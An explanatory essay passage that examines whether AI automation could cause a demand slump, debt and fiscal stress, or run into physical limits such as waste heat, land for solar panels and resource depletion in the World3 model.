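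| | Before | After, if other spending fills the gap | After, if other spending stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' income | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 70 | 47 |
| Consumption | 70 | 55 | 37 |
| Investment, exports and public spending | 30 | 45 | 30 |
| Total output | 100 | 100 | 67 |

If other spending rises by half, output stays at 100. If it doesn't rise, firms can't sell everything they make, so they cut production and pay out less income, which lowers consumption again. This continues until output has fallen by a third. Owners still receive more than at the start, so they may see little reason to reverse the change. The example leaves out taxes and unemployment benefits, which would make the fall smaller in a real economy.

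An old objection, usually credited to the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, is that production creates its own demand. Every sale is somebody's income, so people together always have enough income to buy everything. But income equals spending in all three columns of the table, at 67 as well as at 100, so that equality doesn't determine where the economy will end up. Output stays at 100 only if somebody borrows what the owners save and spends it, for example on new factories. Lower interest rates normally encourage this, but they may not if rates are already near zero or if firms have too few customers to justify new factories.

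The best-known rebuttal, Frank Flight's *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, was published by the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) two days after the essay and relies on the same accounting. If measured output rises, then consumption, investment, public spending or net exports must be rising too, so output can't boom while total demand collapses. This is a good answer to the idea of Ghost GDP, but not to the later part of the scenario, in which output falls.

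The dispute there is about investment. At the example's spending rates, a 10-point drop in labour's share cuts consumption by 5 per cent of national income. AI investment was already about 2 per cent of American output in early 2026, or $650 billion a year, according to Citadel Securities. Oddly, in Citrini's scenario the largest technology companies spend roughly the same amount on data centres in 2027, $150 to $200 billion a quarter, even though AI is displacing millions of people. If investment grew along with the layoffs, it could offset much of the fall in consumption.

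Full automation would probably make a shortage of demand less likely, at least for a while. In Binder's economy of factories that build factories, owners can spend nearly all their income on more machines, and nobody needs to sell anything to households. A shortage seems more likely if AI replaces office workers quickly but owners can't find enough worth building.

Citadel Securities also argues that displacement would be slow, because firms adopt new technology gradually and many tasks involve physical work, legal liability or trust. If everyone automated at once, computing would become more expensive until people were cheaper for some tasks. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Flight, April 2026) develops this last point and claims that the computing a task needs grows with the square of its complexity. The point is weak against the scenario as written, in which an AI agent at $200 a month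 replaces a product manager who earned $180,000 a year. Computing could become 75 times as expensive before she was the cheaper choice. But the $200 is also an assumption, and the argument about computing costs is a reason to doubt it.

Flight concludes that a lasting slump would need much faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no government response, hardly any new investment and unlimited computing, all at once. These conditions are too demanding. In the example above, automation itself takes only half of workers' income, and output still falls by a third if nothing fills the gap. The slump of the 1930s happened without any replacement of labour. A three-year slump would not need most of Flight's conditions, though one that lasted decades might.

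### Why firms might automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which firms keep laying off workers even though they can see that they will lose customers as a result. Suppose that seven identical firms sell to the same customers, and that a task costs $100 if a person does it and $30 if AI does. Workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30 per cent of their pay elsewhere. Automating one task then saves the firm $70 and costs the industry $35 in sales (half of the lost $70 of pay). But the firm itself loses only a seventh of those sales, or $5, while its rivals lose the other $30.

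In general, if s is the saving per task, ℓ the industry's lost sales and N the number of firms, then

share of tasks each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N)/k

share that would maximise their joint profit = (s − ℓ)/k

where k measures how quickly tasks get harder to automate. With k at $100, each of the seven firms automates 65 per cent of its tasks, when 35 per cent would be best for all of them. A monopolist would stop at 35 per cent. With very many firms the figure is 70 per cent, and profits end up no higher than if nobody had automated. An agreement to hold back would not last, because each firm earns more by automating whatever the others do.

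If AI is easy to install and the saving per task is smaller than the lost sales, firms end up worse off than with no automation. For example, if AI cost $70 a task instead of $30, each firm would save $30 per task and still automate everything, but the industry would lose $35 in sales per task. Very cheap AI avoids this particular problem because the saving is larger than the lost sales.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test several possible solutions. Falling wages delay the problem but don't remove it. Neither a tax on profits nor a universal basic income changes the incentive to automate, although a basic income does give people money to spend. A tax of $30 per automated task, equal to the sales its rivals lose when a firm automates that task, would bring automation down to the level that is best for the firms jointly.

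The model's assumptions limit what it can show about collapse. It covers one industry and one period, and in the basic version owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spend half, and AI costs nothing to install, automation at these prices no longer reduces total sales. The model also leaves out investment. Most importantly, it assumes that a task produces the same output whether a worker or AI does it, and that prices always fall far enough to sell everything, so sales revenue falls but output never does. The model gives a good reason to expect excessive layoffs, but it cannot show whether they would cause a slump.

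Falling profits during mass layoffs would support this argument, because cheaper production normally raises profits and the fall would be hard to explain any other way. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that layoffs have not yet been large enough to test this.

### Debts that depend on wages

Lost wages could do more damage through debt than through reduced spending alone. Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes, and lenders assume that most borrowers will keep earning roughly what they earn now for up to thirty years. Many of the mortgages behind the 2008 crisis were bad from the start. In Citrini Research's scenario, the borrowers have excellent credit records and made 20 per cent down payments, but they can no longer earn a living in their profession.

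Homeowners who lose their jobs to automation first use up their savings and cut other spending to keep up the mortgage. Later some fall behind or sell, and house prices drop in their cities. Their neighbours' houses are then worth less as security, so banks lend less to everyone, and people who still have jobs also spend less.

Lower prices for other goods wouldn't help these borrowers much. Suppose a family earns $6,000 a month and pays $2,000 of it on the mortgage. If its income falls to $4,000, it has $2,000 left after the mortgage instead of $4,000. Even if everything else becomes 20 per cent cheaper, that $2,000 buys only what $2,500 used to. Flight's point that cheaper production raises purchasing power holds for people who keep their income, but payments on a debt fixed in dollars take a larger share of income as wages fall.

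The mortgage chain is slower than the essay implies, though. In the scenario, San Francisco house prices fall by 11 per cent in a year. Someone who made a 20 per cent down payment could still sell the house and repay the loan. Prices would have to fall at that rate for about two years to wipe out the down payment, which leaves time for lenders to renegotiate or for the government to intervene.

Citrini's other chain of financial losses involves life insurers. Private funds lent heavily to software companies, assuming customers would keep renewing their subscriptions, and insurers owned by the same fund managers hold many of those loans. If the loans default, regulators may require the insurers to hold more capital, forcing them to sell assets when buyers are scarce. In the scenario, large fund managers put their software exposure at 7 to 13 per cent of assets, and one large loan falls to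 58 cents on the dollar. If an insurer had 13 per cent of its assets in such loans and all of them fell that far, it would lose 5.5 per cent of its assets. An insurer with capital worth a tenth of its assets would survive but lose more than half of that capital.

### Taxes that depend on wages

Governments could replace the lost spending, but they raise much of their revenue by taxing wages. In Citrini Research's scenario, federal receipts in early 2028 are 12 per cent below official projections while more people need help.

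Suppose that the government in the circular-flow example taxes wages at 30 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent. Before automation it collects 24. After 30 of income moves from workers to owners, it collects 19.5, even if output doesn't fall. To restore its revenue and also give workers back half of the 30 they lost, it would need 39, and the tax on capital would have to rise to about 43 per cent. That is high but not impossible, and the transfer would close about half of the gap in consumption. Trammell and Patel warn that capital might move abroad before such a tax took effect.

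A national government can also borrow for several years. Citrini notes that the United States ran deficits of about 15 per cent of output during the pandemic, which matches the gap in the example. With unsold goods and idle workers, borrowing on that scale need not cause much inflation. Most American states, however, have to balance their budgets, so those that rely on income tax might cut services during a slump.

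Citrini thinks interest-rate cuts and money creation would fail because they can't make human intelligence scarce again. But extra spending can keep shops and factories busy even if it can't restore a product manager's old salary. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, has warned that the central bank might not be able to counter job losses from AI, according to the economics blog MishTalk. She may well be right about jobs. If machines are cheaper than people, firms may meet higher demand by using more machines. Output would then keep growing while households lost their income, and monetary policy can't do much about that.

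### A boom that crowds people out, then fails

An investment boom can hurt households even if total demand is strong. Data centres need builders, copper, turbines and electricity, so other customers have to pay more for these. If prices rise across the economy, the central bank raises interest rates, and families and ordinary firms borrow less. If mortgage rates rise from 6 to 8 per cent, for example, the monthly payment on a 30-year loan of $300,000 goes from about $1,800 to $2,200.

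Flight (2026), in *Infl-AI-tion Risks*, considered this the more immediate danger, and expected AI investment, lower immigration and tariffs to push inflation up. Prices of commodities linked to AI had risen by 65 per cent since January 2023. Bond yields have since diverged from Citrini's scenario, in which the ten-year Treasury yield falls from 4.3 per cent late in 2026 to 3.2 per cent within four months. *Investors Keep Risk-Off Mood Amid AI Spending Concerns* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the actual yield had only just dropped below 5 per cent on 23 October 2026. That looks more like an economy with too much borrowing than one with too little spending, though conflict in the Middle East and government deficits could also keep yields high.

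Higher interest rates and material prices would mostly change who can afford to build, and would not reduce total output unless the central bank raised rates too far. They also can't be at their most severe during a shortage of demand, because the heavy investment behind them would make up for weak consumption. But one problem could follow the other. An investment boom might hide the effect of lost wages for several years, and spending would then fall sharply when the boom ended.

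The boom could also end because AI disappoints, and output would then fall without a post-human transition. BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), the annual report of the bank that serves the world's central banks, credits optimism about AI with encouraging investment and keeping credit easy to get. Flight's *Elastic Expectations* (2026) points out that the value of AI companies depends on how long they can keep earning high profits. If competition removed those profits, share prices would fall, lenders would stop paying for data centres, and builders and chip makers would lose their orders.

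Falling share prices would also reduce consumption. Suppose that American households own $50 trillion of shares, that prices fall by 38 per cent as in Citrini's scenario, and that people spend three cents less a year for each dollar they lose. Annual consumption would drop by about $570 billion, not much less than a year of AI investment at the early-2026 rate. If that investment also fell by half, the combined drop would be nearly 3 per cent of output, enough for a serious recession even without bank failures.

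Investors had begun to worry about a failed boom by October 2026. The Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, had its worst week in months in mid-October, when fear of Chinese competition hit chip makers, according to International Business Times' *Investors Rotated Out of the AI Trade and Geopolitical Tensions Soared* (2026). The fall was far short of a crash, but a failed boom requires fewer new assumptions than the other chains, since ordinary investment booms have failed before. It would also be easier to recover from, because employers would still need people.

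### What the labour market shows

American unemployment was 4.28 per cent when Citadel Securities replied to Citrini in February 2026. For it to reach 10.2 per cent by June 2028, about 10 million more people would have to be out of work, an increase of more than 350,000 a month. There were 11 per cent more job advertisements for software engineers, who should be among the first to suffer, than a year earlier, and data centres were creating construction jobs. Citadel also found that the share of people who use AI at work every day was fairly stable.

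Some companies blame AI for job cuts. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and more than 100,000 layoffs at technology companies in 2025, over half of which employers attributed mainly or partly to AI. These statements are weak evidence, because a manager who hired too many people in 2021 would rather blame AI than admit the mistake. Even if AI caused all of the 2025 layoffs, 100,000 jobs are less than 0.1 per cent of American employment.

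The best evidence of harm concerns young workers. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in a study of payroll records, known as "Canaries", that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. In their August 2026 update the gap is 19 per cent, though the title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

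Economists disagree about the cause. The gap began to open in late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, but interest rates were also rising quickly and technology companies were cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic. The Stanford group replied by comparing jobs within the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that affects all of a firm's jobs equally. They also found the pattern outside the technology industry. Both findings make AI a more likely cause, but higher interest rates could still affect some jobs in a firm more than others. For example, a firm could cancel its long-term software projects and stop hiring junior programmers but keep its receptionists.

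Even if AI caused the whole gap, the effect on total spending would be small so far. The gap can widen without anyone losing work if other jobs grow faster. But if the whole gap reflects lost jobs, and these young workers make up 2 per cent of all employees, total employment is 0.4 per cent lower. They also earn less than older colleagues and few have mortgages, whereas Citrini's scenario depends on well-paid mid-career workers losing their jobs.

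## How much heat and land a fast-growing economy would use

Physical limits usually last longer than recessions. Everything that uses energy gives off heat, and factories, mines and power stations need land. Binder's estimates of how fast an automated economy could double leave out both heat and land. At ordinary growth rates, it would take centuries for either to stop the economy, but at explosive rates both could do so within ten to thirty years.

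### How a planet loses heat

Almost all the energy that people use soon turns into heat. Air and water can carry heat away from a power station, but nothing can carry it away from Earth, because space is nearly empty. The planet can lose heat only by giving off infrared radiation. Do the Math (2011), the blog of the American physicist Tom Murphy, explains that radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, measured in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). If people add heat, Earth therefore warms until it radiates the extra amount:

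new temperature = old temperature × ((S + H)/S)^(1/4)

Here S is the sunlight Earth absorbs and H is the heat people add. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, puts S at about 121,500 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts), after subtracting the 30 per cent of sunlight Earth reflects. People use about 18 TW. With an average surface temperature of 15 °C, or 288 kelvin, the formula gives about 0.01 °C of warming from today's energy use.

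Greenhouse gases warm the planet differently, by making it harder for heat to escape. Naudé estimates that waste heat now has about a thirtieth of the effect of carbon dioxide. Replacing coal with nuclear power would stop the emissions but not the waste heat, so this limit applies to a clean economy too.

### Four centuries at ordinary growth

Murphy asked what would happen if energy use kept growing by 2.3 per cent a year, or tenfold every century. Energy use in the United States has grown faster, by 2.9 per cent a year since 1650, according to Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011). At 2.3 per cent, human energy use would rise from 18 TW to about 160,000 TW after 400 years, more than all the sunlight Earth absorbs. Earth's average temperature would then be about 83 °C, and it would reach the boiling point of water after about 414 years.

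Murphy considers this extrapolation unrealistic and made it to show that growth in energy use can't continue indefinitely, according to UC San Diego Today, his university's magazine. The extrapolation works well for that purpose because changing the inputs hardly changes the result. If Earth could absorb ten times as much waste heat before boiling, growth could last only a century longer.

### Thirty years at explosive growth

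Naudé applies the same formula to an economy that grows 35 per cent a year because of an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. He assumes that energy use grows 0.9 times as fast as output, and concludes that the oceans would boil about 26 years after the superintelligence arrived. He puts the correct growth rate of energy use, 0.315 (0.9 × 0.35), into his equation, but mistakenly divides by 0.35 to find the time. Dividing by 0.315 gives 30 years, which is also the rounded figure he uses elsewhere.

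The table shows when smaller amounts of warming would arrive. These dates are arithmetic from the formula, not forecasts by Murphy or Naudé.

| Warming from waste heat alone | Heat that people add | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at Naudé's corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 1,700 TW | 200 | 14 |
| 3 °C | 5,100 TW | 249 | 18 |
| 10 °C | 17,800 TW | 303 | 22 |
| 85 °C (boiling) | 220,000 TW | 414 | 30 |

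The earlier rows matter more than the last one. DSHR's Blog's *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out that Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before its surface reached 100 °C. Naudé cites a wet-bulb temperature limit of 35 °C, a measure that combines heat and humidity. Above that limit, the body can't cool itself, and people die within about six hours.

The formula gives the temperature at which Earth would eventually settle, but the ocean would delay the warming. By a rough calculation, the delay would be about two years if only the top 100 metres of water had to warm, and about a decade if the whole ocean did. Energy use at Naudé's rate would grow 23-fold in a decade.

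The formula also leaves out water vapour, a greenhouse gas that would bring the warming forward because warmer air holds more of it. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps a little under 4 watts per square metre and, by most estimates, causes about 3 °C of warming. Waste heat of about 2,000 TW would add as much heat per square metre. At Naudé's rate, energy use would reach that level in 15 years, bringing about 3 °C of warming three years sooner than the formula predicts.

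The 0.9 is the weakest part of Naudé's calculation. He calls it a correlation, which measures how closely output and energy use move together, not how much energy use rises when output does. The two could be perfectly correlated even if energy use always grew half as fast as output. In that case, 3 °C of warming would take 32 years and boiling would take 54.

The physics shows only that energy use on Earth has to stop growing before Naudé's date, which he presents as a time by which human civilisation may end. Heat calculations can't show whether civilisation would survive the end of growth.

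### Deadlines based on data centres

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) reaches a similar result without assuming a superintelligence. Robert Nachtrieb works at MIT's business school and Steven Smith at the rocket company Blue Origin. They define the "Kelvin Limit" as the point where waste heat brings Earth's surface to 100 °C, and calculate that people would reach it in 67 years if energy use grew at 15 per cent a year.

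That 15 per cent is the recent growth rate of electricity use in data centres, but Nachtrieb and Smith apply it to the world's total energy use, which they put at about 20 TW. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 0.055 TW, or less than 0.3 per cent of that total. If energy use grew by 15 per cent a year in data centres and by 2 per cent everywhere else, it would take about a century to reach the limit.

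The 67-year estimate also contains a smaller error in the opposite direction. The estimate matches a starting temperature of 255 kelvin (−18 °C), which would be Earth's average without greenhouse gases. Starting from the real average of 15 °C shortens it to 62 years.

Nachtrieb and Smith also expect AI to use as much electricity as the rest of the world by about 2050. From their starting share of 1.5 per cent in 2024, this would happen around 2052 if all other electricity use stopped growing, and around 2059 if other use grew at 3 per cent a year. DSHR's Blog adds that building 15 per cent more data centres every year would take a lot of energy, which Nachtrieb and Smith's figures seem to leave out. But the assumption that 15 per cent growth lasts for a century matters far more than these corrections.

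Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, write the world's total heat output as today's level, minus the waste that AI eliminates, plus the heat of running AI. They expect that planning better routes for the world's 40,000 large ships would take little computing and save a lot of fuel. If each joule used for computing saved ten joules elsewhere, using more AI would reduce total heat. They give no growth rate or date.

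The trade is attractive, but it could save only a little energy compared with what explosive growth would add. Even if AI halved the energy people now use, growth at Naudé's rate would bring it back to today's level in about two years. Cutting fuel use is valuable mainly because it reduces carbon emissions.

Zhu and Zhu also write that Earth's heat outlet is already near its maximum capacity. The outlet has no fixed maximum, since a warmer planet always radiates more heat. The limit is how much warming people and other living things can tolerate.

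An even shorter countdown, which appeared in 2026, gives less than 6.5 years until accumulated heat crosses critical ecological thresholds. It assumes that Earth's energy imbalance will at best stay constant. This imbalance, the heat Earth absorbs minus the heat it radiates, is about 1 watt per square metre, or 500 TW. Greenhouse gases cause nearly all of it, so the countdown would continue even if everyone switched off their data centres. For data centres to produce 500 TW of heat within 6.5 years, their energy use would have to quadruple every year. At 15 per cent annual growth, it would rise less than threefold over that period, to about 0.15 TW.

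### The least heat a computation can give off

If computers kept getting more efficient, AI could grow for a time without using more energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer identified a limit to this. Erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

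*Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) estimates that the logic gates in modern chips use a thousand to a million times this minimum each time they switch. If the number of operations doubled every two years, closing that gap could keep energy use flat for 20 to 40 years. If it doubled every 1.2 years, like output in Binder's central case, energy use could stay flat for only 12 to 24 years. After that, every extra operation would need extra energy, unless engineers built reversible computers, which could in principle avoid Landauer's limit because they don't erase information.

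Technosphere's *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* argues that real computers can't reach even Landauer's minimum, which assumes ideal conditions that no working machine meets. It concludes that the heat of computing rules out explosive growth driven by AI. The premise may well be right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a chip using 1,000 watts could do the work of one person. Ten billion of these chips would more than double the world's workforce, use 10 TW and warm the planet by less than 0.01 °C. Heat from factories and power stations would warm the planet much sooner than heat from AI computing would.

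Getting heat out of a chip is more difficult. A reader's comment on DSHR's Blog cites a 2003 calculation that switches packed as tightly as possible and running at the minimum energy per bit would give off 5 to 10 megawatts per square centimetre, roughly a thousand times as much as the surface of the Sun. Chip designers can avoid this by spacing the switches out, which takes more material and room.

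### Growth without more energy

*Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* describes a long dispute between natural scientists, who tend to think that finite resources limit growth, and economists, who reply that people find substitutes and learn to use resources more efficiently. Economic output is measured in money, so it can rise without any extra heat. For example, a better medicine may take no more energy to make than a worse one.

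World energy use per dollar of output has fallen by about 1.1 per cent a year in recent decades. If that continued while output grew at 35 per cent a year, energy use would still grow at about 34 per cent a year, and boiling would be 28 years away. Savings may instead depend on how much the economy grows, because each new factory can be fitted with better equipment. If energy use grows by 2.3 per cent when output grows by 3.4 per cent, it grows about two-thirds as fast as output. At that ratio, an economy growing at 35 per cent a year would reach 3 °C after 24 years and boiling after 40.

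For energy use to stay flat at that rate of growth, energy per unit of output would have to fall by about 30 per cent a year. Heavy industry couldn't do this for long. Binder notes that the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy, so perfect efficiency would let output double just once more without using more energy.

Greater efficiency can also increase total energy use by making things cheaper. This is called the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that better steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Litowitz and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. The price of reaching a fixed test score fell a thousandfold between late 2021 and late 2024, but they expect American electricity use for AI to rise from 53–76 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 165–326 in 2028. Whether total energy use rises depends on how much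 demand grows, though Zhu and Zhu treat the increase as guaranteed. If each answer takes half as much energy and people ask for 1.5 times as many, energy use falls by a quarter.

Output could grow for longest if people spent a growing share of their income on things that need little energy, such as music, care or software. Murphy, in *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, accepts that output can grow faster than energy use, but only up to a point. There is good reason to agree with him, because scarce necessities rarely stay very cheap. If output grew by 2 per cent a year for 350 years while energy use stayed the same, the economy would become about a thousand times larger. Energy, food and steel would then be a tiny part of total spending, even though nobody could produce more energy.

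This could keep ordinary growth below the heat limit for a long time. It helps Binder's economy much less, because that economy grows by making more machines, buildings and power stations.

### Solar power and space

Solar panels and wind turbines use sunlight that Earth would mostly have absorbed anyway, which is why Zhu and Zhu call them thermodynamically safe. They are better than nuclear reactors, which release all their energy as new heat, including the large part that never becomes electricity. But solar panels are darker than most of the ground they cover, so they absorb some sunlight that the ground would have reflected.

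Suppose a desert reflects 35 per cent of sunlight and a panel reflects 10 per cent. At the sunny site in Binder's design, sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night, and panels convert about 40 of those watts to electricity. Panels there would absorb 50 watts per square metre more than the sand, so each watt of electricity would add 1.25 watts of heat to the planet. On darker ground that reflects 15 per cent, each would add only a quarter of a watt. A solar-powered economy could therefore grow larger before it overheated the planet, but it would still add heat.

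A fast-growing economy would also eventually need more sunlight than Earth receives. Satellites could collect more and beam the energy down, but that would add heat to the planet, just as a reactor does. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) finds that continued exponential growth in energy use would make a planet like Earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, whether the energy came from its star or from the planet itself.

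Moving industry off Earth would avoid this problem, because its heat would not reach the ground. Computing is the easiest industry to move, since its results can be transmitted to Earth rather than shipped. Nachtrieb and Smith call solar collection in space the obvious next step if AI's demand keeps growing, and report that SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres.

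Data centres are hard to cool in space. Zhu and Zhu explain that a vacuum carries no heat away, so a data centre in orbit has to get rid of all its heat by radiation. A flat radiator at room temperature loses at most about 900 watts per square metre from its two sides together, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need more than a square kilometre of radiator. Rocket launches also release heat, and Zhu and Zhu argue that a data centre has to run in orbit long enough to offset the heat from its own launch.

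Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that expanding into space and using the Sun's entire output would let growth of 15 per cent a year continue for only about 133 years longer than staying on Earth would. Energy used in space would not heat Earth unless people sent it back, so the heat limit applies only to industry on Earth.

### How soon land would run out

At 40 watts per square metre, supplying today's energy use of 18 TW would take about 450,000 square kilometres of solar panels, roughly the area of Sweden. According to Binder, panels on all the world's land would deliver about 6,000 TW. Energy use would have to double 8.4 times to reach that level, which would take about ten years if it doubled every 1.2 years along with the automated economy he describes. The table is calculated from these figures.

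| Doublings | Years | Power used | Share of all land under panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18 TW | 0.3% |
| 4 | 4.8 | 290 TW | 5% |
| 6 | 7.2 | 1,150 TW | 19% |
| 7 | 8.4 | 2,300 TW | 38% |
| 8 | 9.6 | 4,600 TW | 77% |
| 8.4 | 10 | 6,000 TW | 100% |

Halfway through the decade, panels would cover only about 5 per cent of the land. Farms occupy about a third of the world's land, so panels would start to displace them during the tenth year even if they covered every desert, forest and ice sheet first. But panel owners would want sunny, flat land near factories much earlier, and could outbid farmers for it.

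The ten-year estimate is the fast case, which assumes that people consume none of the automated economy's output. Binder's 1.2-year doubling time probably also depends on burning fossil fuels. If people consume some of the output, the economy doubles every 2.2 years and would need all the land after about 18 years. Converting today's economy would add a few years. Copper might run short before land does. On Binder's figures, known copper resources would be enough for only about 28 per cent of the panels and wiring, although aluminium could replace some of the copper.

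Using more efficient solar panels and covering the oceans with them would delay the limit only briefly. Murphy estimates in *Galactic-scale energy*, a 2011 post reprinted by Resilience, that perfectly efficient panels would allow 70 more years of growth at 2.3 per cent a year, and that covering the oceans as well would allow another 55. If energy use doubled every 1.2 years, these changes would add less than three years and about two years, respectively.

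Erdil and Besiroglu note that towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so people could build on about 67 times as much as now. They argue that even if land use had to rise in step with output, growth could still become explosive if full automation took no more than two decades. A 67-fold rise over 20 years averages about 23 per cent a year, so growth could well exceed 30 per cent in at least one of those years, which is all their definition of explosive growth requires.

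Nuclear power would need far less land than solar, but its waste heat would reach the limit of 3 °C of warming at about 5,100 TW, or 285 times today's energy use. Solar panels would run out of land at 333 times today's use. With either source, an economy on Earth therefore has room for about eight more doublings of energy use.

### Why growth might stop earlier

Energy use on Earth has to stop growing eventually, but it may stop before it reaches these limits. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow AI first. Expensive electricity would make AI less profitable, chips and software could become more efficient, and companies could run short of good training data, perhaps by 2032. People might also decide they have enough energy. Energy use of 5,100 TW would be over 600 kilowatts for every person alive, nearly 70 times what an American uses now.

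But the economy could use that much energy even if consumers didn't want it. In Binder's automated economy, most output goes into building more factories, and countries competing for military power could keep building them. The heat would also spread around the whole planet, so a country that produced a tenth of it would get all the benefits of its growth but suffer only part of the warming it caused. Each country would therefore have a reason to keep growing.

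*Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* adds damage from waste heat to a standard growth model and finds that growth can last only if people do something about the heat. They could tax it, move industry into space or limit energy use. At ordinary growth rates, warming from waste heat would take about 50 years to rise from one degree to three. At Naudé's corrected rate it would take less than four years, about as long as it now takes to plan and build a large power station, so at that rate governments would have to agree on limits while the warming was still too small to notice.

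## Three arguments for ecological collapse

Industrial growth could ruin ecosystems well before waste heat or a shortage of land stopped it. Some writers expect ordinary growth to exhaust resources or poison its surroundings within decades. Others blame acceleration itself, because a society that grows ever faster needs new inventions at ever shorter intervals. A third concern is that automated industry could destroy the soil, water or air that people need and keep operating.

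### Overshoot in the World3 model

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and three co-authors, used a computer model of the world economy called World3. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), by Nebel, Kling and colleagues, describes the two feedback loops that drive growth in the model. More people have more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later. More factories produce more output, and owners invest part of it in further factories.

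Other links hold growth back. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) describes one in which more people leads to more industry, more industry causes more pollution, and pollution cuts harvests. Resource depletion also holds growth back, because miners use the best deposits first, so extracting the same amount of metal or fuel takes more and more machinery.

Suppose a country's factories produce goods worth 100 a year, and owners must spend 20 of that to replace worn-out equipment. Mining costs 5 and people consume 65, which leaves 30 to invest, 10 more than replacement requires. If poorer deposits raise the cost of mining to 20 and people still consume 65, only 15 is left, 5 less than replacement requires. Factories then wear out faster than owners replace them and output falls, while the remaining deposits keep getting worse.

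Delays cause growth to pass the limit instead of levelling off below it. In the standard version of World3, lasting pollution takes 20 years to cause harm, so people can keep polluting for two decades after passing a safe level.

Herrington, in *Update to limits to growth*, compared four scenarios from the 2004 edition of the model with data on ten variables, including population, food, industrial output and pollution. The last column of the table shows how often each scenario came closest to the data, and a tie counts for every scenario involved.

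| Scenario | Assumption | What ends growth | Closest fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Late twentieth-century trends continue | Resources run short, then collapse | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Pollution, then a steeper collapse | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptionally fast innovation | Cost of the technology, then a moderate decline | 7 |
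| Stabilised world | Fast innovation, small families and a limit on industrial output | People choose to stop | 3 |

None of these collapses is an extinction. *The Limits to Growth model* (Herrington, 2022) uses "collapse" to mean that later generations are much worse off than earlier ones. In the pollution scenario, welfare stops rising around 2030 and the collapse begins around 2040.

### Why a good fit says little about the fall

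The two best-fitting scenarios end very differently but hardly diverge before 2020, so the data are little help in choosing between them. Someone who gave collapse a 30 per cent chance before seeing the data should still give it about 30 per cent afterwards.

The stabilised-world scenario gives an even better reason for doubt. It assumes that from 2002 people deliberately limited industrial output and had smaller families. The world as a whole did not decide to do this, yet most of the scenario's values were within 20 per cent of the data. We can't learn much about the other scenarios from this test if this one nearly passed it.

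Resource use shows why the rising part of a curve contains so little information about the peak. If consumption grows at a rate g, and the stock would last M years at today's consumption, it runs out after

T = ln(1 + gM)/g

With g at 3 per cent and M at 100 years, the stock runs out in 46 years. Doubling the stock extends this only to 65 years. If shortages don't affect consumption until shortly before the end, consumption is the same in both cases for the first 40 years. The formula therefore supports the warning in *The Limits to Growth* that larger reserves delay exhaustion only briefly, but it also shows that decades of accurate prediction can't establish how large the reserves are.

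Nebel and colleagues used a program to adjust 35 of the model's constants to improve the fit. This reduced the total error by 18 per cent compared with business as usual, and the new version collapses between 2024 and 2030 because resources run short. But some of the adjusted constants are implausible. The delay before pollution does harm rose from 20 years to 116, and the share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75 to 102 per cent, which is impossible. The estimate of total resources, which determines when the collapse starts, also depended on the program's starting value.

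Nebel and colleagues accept that their fit is valid only for the "rising edge" of the curves, since people would reorganise the economy during a collapse, while World3 keeps its relationships fixed. They still read a fall in the United Nations' Human Development Index after 2019, and a higher death rate in 2020, as possible signs of the downturn. The pandemic is a simpler explanation for both, and the index had passed its 2019 level again by 2023. By October 2026, about two-fifths of their window had passed without a worldwide collapse. netzero2050, in *Limits to Growth Update*, reports a separate check by Berndt Warm, who used vehicle production as a proxy for all industry and found a later and gentler downturn. Vehicle production is a poor guide to the world economy, though, because it could fall simply because people have enough cars.

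Economists raised a different objection from the start. Robert Solow argued in 1973 that scarcity would raise the price of a resource, so people would use less of it and look for substitutes. World3 has no prices that could have this effect. Solow was largely right about resources, since drillers and miners found far more fuel than the first scenario assumed. His argument is weaker for pollution, because polluters often pay nothing for the damage they do to the atmosphere, for example, so there is no price that could rise and discourage them.

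Checking the model's assumptions is more useful than checking its curves. The technology scenario assumes that polluting emissions fall to 10 per cent below their 2000 level by 2020 and to 48 per cent below it by 2040. Herrington points out that carbon dioxide emissions have been rising. This counts against the soft landing, even though that scenario was most often the closest fit.

### The planetary-boundaries assessment

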